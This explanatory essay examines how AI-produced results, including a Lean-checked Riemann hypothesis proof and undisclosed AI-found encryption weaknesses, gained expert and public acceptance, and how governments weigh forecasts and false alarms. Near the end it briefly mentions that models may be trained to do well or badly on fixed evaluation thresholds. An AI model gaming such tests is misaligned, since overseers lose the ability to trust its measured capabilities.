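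Mathematicians have proved many theorems, some of them useful, by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a generalized version of it. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, for example, is fast, but the guarantee that it never makes a mistake depends on the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. If that hypothesis is true, trying about 106,000 values is enough to test a 100-digit number. Alpöge and Claude's theorem supplies the missing guarantee, and people can rely on it without understanding the argument.

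### From the first proof to the right one

In his August essay, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao had described the work that remained. He separates generating a proof from the later stages of exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. Canonicalization means finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof", the version that ends up in textbooks. Tao calls it the most valuable part of the process. He expects proofs to become abundant and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages.

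By the end of November the Riemann proof had completed the first stage and was partly through the second. Referees normally judge whether an argument is correct after someone has explained it, but here the kernels had confirmed correctness before the explaining had properly begun. A future referee of a readable version will therefore not need to question the theorem, but will still have to check that the written argument proves it, since a mistake in the exposition would mislead anyone who tried to use the method elsewhere.

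Alpöge expected much shorter arguments to follow, and Sernau's rewrite may be a first step towards canonicalization. But shorter code is not necessarily easier to understand, and Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because models tend to explain trivial steps at length and rush through the interesting ones. The referees for First Proof had made the same complaint.

The later stages also bring less reward. In their essay *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that teaching, explaining and connecting results should now earn the recognition that used to go to whoever proved a theorem first. They compare mathematics to a city that uses gold as money and is visited by strangers who can make gold. Once gold is common, there is little point in fighting over it. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic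 since July, though he says he held these views before then.

Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a collaboration open to anyone. One of its stated goals is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can read.

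## What decided acceptance in these cases

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof in a day, although nobody could explain it. Hales and Ferguson could explain their proof of the Kepler conjecture well, but the conjecture took 16 years to settle completely. The table compares these two cases with ten others. The times are approximate because acceptance has no official date.

| Result | Announced | Time until experts accepted it as correct | What settled it | Understood? | Did the first reaction err? |
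| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85 | 1956 | At once | A short proof that people could read | Yes | Right about the theorem, too harsh on the program |
| AM's discoveries | 1976 | Concepts already known; the account of how AM found them failed in 1984 | A comparison of the thesis with the program | Partly, later | Yes, too trusting |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Months for specialists, up to two decades for others | Referees' own program, then a second proof and a formal one | The strategy, but not every case | Partly, too doubtful |
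| No plane of order 10 | 1988 | Months | Lam's argument that errors would not hide a plane; certificates in 2020 | No | Probably right, but with too little checking |
| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | Days | Checks by hand and by other programs | Barely | Not about correctness |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Seven years to publication, 16 to a formal proof | The formal proof | Yes | No, the caution was reasonable |
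| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | A week | CASP's blind test | Not how proteins fold | No |
| New materials from GNoME and A-Lab | 2023 | Never, as announced | Reanalysis of the published data | Yes, the errors | Yes, too trusting |
| Ten Erdős problems | October 2025 | Never, as new solutions | Earlier papers with the solutions | Yes | Yes, OpenAI was too trusting |
| Unit distance disproof | May 2026 | Almost at once | Specialists who read it | Largely | No |
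| Navier–Stokes blow-up | September 2026 | Weeks | Lean | Only the strategy | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | A day | Lean, with a statement already in Mathlib | Not yet | No |

Human proofs have also met with long waits and mistaken acceptance. Fukui recalls that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, a referee's questions exposed a gap, and the repaired version appeared in May 1995. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case stayed open until 2004, when two of them settled it in a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

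### Rival explanations

How easy a result was to check explains most of the times in the table. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture fitted on a page and the unit distance argument on a few, while twelve referees could not fully check Hales and Ferguson's text and calculations. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, but computers did most of the checking, so in practice it was easier to check than 250 difficult pages. The plane of order 10 is an exception. Nobody repeated Lam's search at the time, but mathematicians believed the result anyway, partly because it agreed with what they expected. The A-Lab results were easy to check, since critics worked mostly from the graphs and files in the paper itself, but this made no difference until somebody checked them.

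It also helps if outsiders set the test before the result arrives. CASP's organisers chose AlphaFold's proteins, and Mathlib's contributors had written down the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. By contrast, Lenat himself recognised AM's discoveries in its output, and A-Lab's own software classified its syntheses as successes or failures. But a test set in advance is not much use without an easy way to check the answers. Kepler stated his conjecture in 1611, and that did not speed up the refereeing of the proof.

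Reputation mostly affects whose claims get considered, and it can also discourage checking. Fukui cites the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky, who found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. The error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hardest arguments in detail. Yet DeepMind's reputation did not protect GNoME's claims for long, and OpenAI's embarrassment in October 2025 did not keep specialists from accepting its unit distance disproof seven months later. Commercial interests seem to have affected announcements more than what experts ended up believing. Alpöge wrote that the timing of his release was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), but the timing would not have changed the results of the checks.

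Experts accepted the order-10, Robbins and Riemann results without understanding them, so a lack of understanding was not enough to make them reject a result. Gamburd ranks proofs by how much of them a human mind has followed. He argues that people still understood why the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were true, and that the turning point comes where people lose this understanding, though he allows for a few contested exceptions in earlier centuries. The order-10 search and the Robbins proof suggest that mathematicians had already accepted, without much trouble, some results they did not understand well.

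A lack of understanding affects how much experts value a result. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mathematician who instinctively felt that an apparently AI-written paper should meet different standards from one written without AI a year earlier. Doubts about its correctness did not explain his unease. The essay attributes part of such unease to questions about authorship, responsibility and attention, now that people are no longer the only ones producing mathematics.

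In the table, the people with the most to lose were often the quickest to agree, including the researchers whose methods AlphaFold overtook and Frank Allaire, who had hoped to finish his own four-colour proof. This seems to count against the idea that experts resist whatever threatens their standing, but these people were also the best able to check the results. Their expertise may have outweighed any resentment, and twelve famous cases that differ in many ways are not enough to separate the two effects. Experiments can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

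### Judges who did not know

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics using rules based on specialists' judgement. An early evaluation was hard to interpret, partly because it was not blind. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) therefore hid the source of each recommendation.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

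Each prescriber received 80 ratings. The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 52 times, or 65 per cent. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, and the student got 30 per cent. The best specialist had 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than MYCIN, so the test suggests MYCIN was about as good as the specialists but not clearly better. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases was a small sample.

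The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case four of them would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rated it unacceptable. A blind test keeps prejudice about the source out of the ratings, but it cannot establish the right answer when specialists disagree. It also doesn't show whether doctors will use the program, and Yu and colleagues listed acceptability, cost and legal questions as unresolved.

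### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. The forecasting task was to predict either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in the first task and 90 to 97 per cent larger in the second, so the model was the better choice in both.

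People who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. In the first study, those who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing a person make larger errors did not consistently reduce confidence in the person. In three of the four studies that tested this comparison, even participants who had seen the model outperform the person were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger in people whom an algorithm threatens to replace.

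People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The measure was

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

For example, a person who starts at 143 pounds and moves to 152 has given the advice a weight of 9/20, or 0.45. Participants gave the estimate an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought the same estimate came from other people.

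A later experiment compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups made a similar guess and three forecasts about business and politics. Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but the professionals did worse with algorithmic advice because they discounted it. Their behavior looks more like overconfidence than prejudice against machines.

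Neither experiment closely resembles refereeing. Nobody can check a forecast before the event, so people have to judge the forecaster, whereas a mathematician can check the proof. Reviews of the wider literature also find that attitudes depend on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. According to MIT Sloan, another review, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not need personal treatment.

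### The same work with different labels

Other experiments give people identical work and change only what they are told about its author. In *Human or machine?*, readers gave translations an average of 12.35 out of 15 when they were labelled AI and 13.67 when they were labelled human. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) used literary passages with true labels, swapped labels or no labels, and both the 556 human readers and the 13 AI models favoured passages labelled human. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect described in its title in a sample chosen to represent UK adults.

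Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 92 per cent of those who saw the label believed it. Disclosure may harm the author more than the work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

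*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to judging a proof, because its participants rated reasoning. All 505 people read the same news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, but some saw them labeled as human-written, some as AI-written and some with no label. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, they rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average with a human label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. They rated the sound arguments about the same under every label. The human label therefore made readers too lenient toward fallacies, and the AI label did not make them discount good reasoning.

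Beliefs about authorship influence even experts' judgments. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to assess research abstracts. The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written, but their guesses affected their ratings. The abstracts also differed from one another, so the study did not isolate the effect of authorship labels.

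*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting closer to peer review. The study took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only each paper's statement about how its authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. When the statement said that AI had done all the work, all six reviewers gave lower ratings, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Three of the six also gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision.

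Leysen and colleagues object that the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. Doubt about AI-run experiments would be a good reason to look more closely, but the papers were identical except for the statement that AI had run the experiments, so the lower ratings reflected only that statement.

They know of no study that has tested human reviewers in this way. They do cite Sharma, Joachims and Dean, who studied real conference reviews and found that people rated weak papers lower if the papers contained detectable AI text, but did not rate strong papers lower for it. Together with the results for sound arguments, this suggests that good work may lose less from an AI label than mediocre work does. The evidence is thin, and none of it concerns experts judging an important new theorem.

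### When doubt is reasonable

Doubting a claim before reading it need not be prejudice. Suppose that an unknown author sends a journal a sixty-page proof of a famous conjecture. All the numbers in this example are invented. One in 1,000 such proofs is correct, so the odds in favour are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule says how to update the odds when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the proof is right) / (chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

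A referee spends a week on the paper and finds no mistake. This would happen with 90 per cent of correct proofs and, because errors in long papers are hard to find, with 30 per cent of wrong ones. The new odds are

1/999 × 0.9/0.3 = 3/999,

or 1 to 333. The proof is still almost certainly wrong after a week of an expert's time, so an editor can reasonably decline to look for a referee.

Now suppose that the author sends a Lean version that proves Mathlib's own statement of the conjecture. Say that 90 per cent of correct proofs would get this far, and that bugs would let through one wrong proof in 100,000. The odds become

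1/999 × 0.9/0.00001 ≈ 90,

or 90 to 1 in favour. Someone who thinks a machine-written proof is ten times less likely to be right would start near 1 to 10,000 and should still end up at about 9 to 1 in favour.

The result depends heavily on who wrote the formal statement. If the author wrote it, it may be weaker than the conjecture. Suppose that one wrong proof in 100 passes for that reason. The odds are then

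1/999 × 0.9/0.01 ≈ 0.09,

or about 1 to 11. The kernel has accepted both versions, but the second claim is still probably wrong until somebody reads the statement.

The reviewer who declined Fukui's magic-square proof was in the same position as the editor. Fukui calls the reviewer's judgement a forecast, not a finding. Fukui's argument used induction on the number of distinct primes of a certain kind that divide the square's entries. Lean verified the cases with up to two such primes, but the general step needed the claim about square values that he had not proved. Lean also verified that this claim, if true, would imply the theorem. Anyone who wants to continue can therefore start from one clearly stated gap instead of working through all sixty pages.

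A source's track record is less helpful for judging a paper when many papers come from that source. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that issues 100 papers a day. The system's reputation would be the same for all of them, so readers could not use it to pick out the good ones. The paper describes ten results a year with formal proofs as preferable.

### Signs of a new capability

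One accepted result does not establish a capability threshold, the point at which machines can reliably do something they could not do before. According to Jiang and colleagues, Terence Tao ties claims about future capability to a task, a field, tools, cost, human supervision and a standard of success. First Proof's second round specified nearly all of these, while OpenAI's announcement about the ten Erdős problems specified almost none.

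The best single sign that experts would accept a machine's results has been a good record on new problems, with every attempt counted. AlphaFold had such a record at CASP. MYCIN also came first in a blind test on new cases, but computers did not take over prescribing. The test included only ten cases of one disease, which covered too little of the job.

Solving a problem that experts had seriously tried to solve is another sign that more successes will follow. This held for the unit distance conjecture, but it would have misled people in 1996, when EQP proved the Robbins conjecture and no run of similar successes followed. Repeated success is stronger evidence, such as when models from two companies solved famous problems in geometry, algebra, fluid dynamics and number theory between May and November 2026. But even repeated success can mislead, since Lenat's Eurisko won its war-game tournament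 two years in a row, with a good deal of help from Lenat, and didn't lead to much.

Requiring success without human help would exclude Eurisko, but it would also undervalue the Riemann proof, because Alpöge chose the general direction and guided Claude's work. Experts' decisions are informative too. Two years after AlphaFold 2's success, most of the best groups at CASP were using it, and Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students. But AI researchers gave Lenat a prize for AM long before anyone had properly examined how the program worked.

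Gamburd describes stricter tests that two mathematicians have proposed. Timothy Gowers would look for proofs whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. The Jacobian counterexample might fail this test at first, since mathematicians could verify it before anyone could explain where it came from. Peter Sarnak would give a program the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers, in its original elementary form and ask whether it is true. The program would have no access to outside data or theory, and Sarnak expects it to fail. The model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably fail too, because it drew on existing number theory. Sarnak's test measures whether machines can work without human theories, but machines can rely on those theories and still solve problems that people care about.

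A complete record on varied new problems is still the most reliable of these signs, but it takes time to collect. First Proof reported its first properly refereed round in June 2026, a month after the unit distance disproof.

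## From expert acceptance to public recognition

Specialists accepted the Riemann proof within a day because several kernels had checked it. Governments and the public want to know whether AI has become capable enough for them to change their plans, but they have no comparable way to check. They rely on forecasts, company announcements and statements by officials.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay called *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted to the smoke, compared with 10 per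 cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

Yudkowsky argued that people in groups hold back because of "the reluctance to be seen looking foolish". A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would serve as such an alarm for AGI, because after each advance somebody could still say that AGI was decades away, and nobody could prove them wrong. He did not expect experts to help much, citing Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew.

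*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car. Machines have since done all of them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was near. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand on what it would mean.

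Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that alarms are the wrong model for a public debate. People often act on a danger without one decisive event, because evidence builds up or somebody they respect speaks first. She thought making concern less embarrassing was more useful than waiting for an alarm.

Events in 2026 support each of them in part. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned about encryption that December, and large companies backed the warning within a day, which looks very much like a response to an alarm. But the warning concerned one danger with a known remedy. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were probably more impressive, and no government had agreed beforehand what it would do if a machine produced such a proof.

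### Forecasts and outcomes

A society could do without an alarm if experts reliably saw advances coming. The table compares some of their forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee Sedol against AlphaGo at Go, March 2016 | Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | It happened |
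| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20.4% chance (experts), 20.5% (superforecasters) | Proofs in September and November 2026, prizes pending |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Most Go professionals also expected Lee, one of the best players in the world, to win. They had studied the five games in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and had seen mistakes that Lee would have exploited. They may well have been right about that version, but DeepMind then spent five months improving it. Experts who judge a system by its published results are judging an older version. The same delay applies today when companies have newer models they haven't released.

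MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021, when the best model solved 6.9 per cent of them, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected a score of about 50 per cent in 2025. Steinhardt thought this would be surprisingly fast progress, but a Google model reached that score in June 2022.

The Olympiad figures come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists on average gave a 24.6 per cent probability to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across the tournament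 as a whole. No individual forecaster in either group beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Forecasts for a single year have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on four of the five benchmarks discussed but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch's reviewer suspected that some respondents had judged by how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Forecasts about biology were further off. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, most of the biosecurity experts questioned did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments before 2030, but one had done so by early 2025.

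*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular panel that the institute now runs with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

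The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, and the Clay rules require a two-year wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2 per cent chance, mainly because of this rule. He gave 2030 a 40 per cent chance, about twice the panel's median. The low medians therefore partly reflect expectations about when the institute will recognise a solution. The question for 2030 is still formally open, although AI has already produced proofs for two of the problems.

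Mayland's forecast depended most on how seriously to take Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 20 months later. Hassabis was wrong about the company but nearly right about the date, and the panelists who discounted his remark because of his job lost useful information. But one good forecast does not make executives reliable, and OpenAI made its false claim about the ten Erdős problems in the same year as his remark.

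The last row of the table uses a measure by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR finds out how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record stood at an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, which is fewer than two doublings from the Mythos result.

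The same survey asked panelists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer among experts was 2050. This answer predicts when experts will be convinced, which could be well after AGI arrives. The difference is easy to overlook, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error in how it had framed an earlier question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

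### Experts and the public

Members of the public also answer many of the panel's questions, and they generally expect slower progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. In the spring of 2026 the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

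The public has also changed its mind less. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters (to 7.89), by 0.20 among experts (to 8.06) and by only 0.07 among the public (to 7.25). The survey ended just before the unit distance disproof and months before the prize problems were solved, so it does not show how people reacted to those results.

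People who expect less from AI are not necessarily less worried about it. In the same survey, 57.5 per cent of experts but only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2025, the figures were 56 and 17 per cent. The experts' answers barely differ between the surveys, whereas the public's depend heavily on who takes part and how the question is asked. Roughly two thirds of both experts and the public expected AI to make personal relationships worse.

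Being worried is also different from paying attention. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who forecast AI progress for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but overestimated how prominent AI would become with the public. The forecasters were following AI closely and may have assumed that other people were too.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Measures they adopt early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to prepare.

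A little arithmetic makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that an advance is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and L the extra loss from being late when the advance is real. A government that acts can expect to lose (1 − p)F, because it wastes its effort only if there was nothing there. One that waits can expect to lose pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

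p > F / (F + L).

If acting late would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A government in that position should therefore act on some warnings that are probably wrong.

The formula also shows how the forecasters' mistakes could have affected decisions. Suppose that in 2022 an education ministry was deciding whether to prepare its examinations for AI that could solve Olympiad problems by 2025. At the specialists' probability of 8.6 per cent, preparing made sense only if being late would do at least 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, the harm had to be about 42 times as great. Both groups thought the event unlikely, but a ministry that listened to the superforecasters would have rejected many more precautions than one that listened to the specialists.

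Better forecasts will not settle every disagreement. Suppose two officials both put p at 30 per cent. The first thinks being late would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the second thinks they would be equally bad. The first should then act if p is above 10 per cent, and the second only if it is above 50. So the first will want to act and the second to wait, and studying the benchmarks more carefully will not resolve their disagreement.

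The formula is too simple because it treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting. If a test next month will show whether the advance is real, waiting for it risks only one month's losses. Measures also differ in how much of a burden they impose. Asking a company to explain a result imposes very little, so a small probability is enough to justify it, while banning a product needs much stronger evidence.

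### Weaknesses that outsiders could not see

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public to believe a result without seeing it (Anthropic 2026). They wrote that, during tests of unreleased models, each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that the internet relies on. The companies did not say which systems were affected, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

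They also said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Governments want people to adopt these encryption methods because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break many of the current methods. Both companies moved up their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Rumours had been circulating since November. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk misread a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were sitting on "one or more bombshells" (*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, 2026). On 29 November the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told people not to believe unverified claims, some of which were "flat out wrong" (Wheatley, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, 2026). Three days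 later the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", so although the advice was good, it would have been wrong to dismiss all the rumours as hype.

The confusion grew because Anthropic had published separate papers on 30 November about theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods, and for about a day outsiders could not tell whether the NSA was referring to those. Tangermann (2026) quotes the agency's milder wording under a much stronger headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" in which people feared that banks had only days or weeks left.

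The clearest confirmation came from Britain. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms now in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published papers. His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves, so his statement may not be fully independent of the Americans'. Both agencies had also been urging people to adopt the new standards for years, and Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that the British deadlines "aren't optional".

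There are still good reasons to believe the announcement. Two competing companies made the same kind of discovery, and two governments staked some credibility on it. Bringing a migration forward by years is also expensive, which makes it better evidence than a press release. But outsiders cannot judge from any of this how serious the weaknesses are. The British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately.

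Cryptographers can sometimes prove such a claim in public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anybody can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A Lean proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem matches the claim. A company that could factor a very large number could prove it without revealing its method by publishing the factors, which anyone can multiply. The December findings may be too small, or too sensitive, for such a demonstration.

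Most organisations did not need to settle the matter, because they had already been told to adopt the remedy. If the alarm was false, they would lose only the extra expense of adopting it sooner. Suppose hurrying would cost a firm 2 million dollars more and being late would cost it 40 million. It should hurry if the probability of serious trouble is above 2/42, or about 5 per cent. Waiting may also be worse than it looks, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

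### The case against haste

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green energy. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, but it cost 7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million. A government therefore cannot assume that every advance will come sooner than experts predict.

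False alarms also become more harmful as they accumulate. If officials announce a false emergency, fewer people will respond to the next announcement, so F should include the lost trust as well as the wasted money. Hurried changes also do damage. An engineer who rushes to replace a bank's encryption may introduce an ordinary bug that is easier to exploit than the mathematical weakness.

AI companies have an interest in announcing milestones, and most of the harm from overreaction falls on others. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. This gave them reasons to exaggerate what a model can do and to play down its risks.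 The December statement was also partly a policy argument, which opposed slowing legitimate cryptography research on the grounds that adversaries would make the same discoveries anyway.

These are reasons to check announcements and to begin with cheap, reversible measures. They are weaker reasons for doing nothing, because a company's motives don't affect whether its result is correct.

### Agreeing on the alarm beforehand

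A reader commenting on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* wondered whether people could build one. Most of the proposed remedies are attempts to do so by deciding beforehand what will count as an important advance.

The simplest approach is to register problems in advance. Epoch AI has done this with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research problems, which it discusses with the mathematician Daniel Litt in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Nobody can say afterwards that a problem was chosen because a machine solved it. But the forecasting panel's difficulty with the Clay rules shows that the wording matters. A register meant to give early warning should record when a proof passes its checks, and record prizes separately. Mathematics also has the advantage of clear answers, but governments are usually more concerned about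 hacking or biology.

For those subjects, regular blind tests like CASP would be more useful, with new tasks in every round and every attempt counted. A test can become too easy, as MATH did, so the organisers have to keep replacing it. A more serious limitation is that they can test only the models they have access to. The cryptographic weaknesses were found by unreleased models, which no public contest would have included.

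Independent evaluators with access to those models could fill the gap. In late November several leading cryptographers, including Green and Vaikuntanathan, formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to review claimed breaks and advise on how to disclose them. Such a group could examine a secret result and publish answers to a few fixed questions: whether the mathematics is correct, which kinds of system it affects, and how much it reduces the work needed for an attack. Whitehouse answered the first question and part of the second. An answer to the third would have done the most to calm people or make them hurry. The drawbacks are that more people would learn the secret, and that a group that depends on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them.

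The last remedy is to tie policy to test results beforehand. OpenAI has a version of this. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it at first limited the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response, so outsiders had to rely on its word at each stage. A government could set its own thresholds, have independent evaluators run the tests, and say in advance which measures would follow. Officials would have less reason to worry about looking foolish if they were carrying out a plan.

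Fixed thresholds can fail too, because companies may train models to do well or badly on the particular test, and the people who set the thresholds may overlook the same things as the forecasters. Governments can limit the harm by making each measure expire after, say, six months unless a second test supports it. If that halves the harm from a false alarm, a government that used to need a 10 per cent probability before acting can reasonably act at about 5 per cent.
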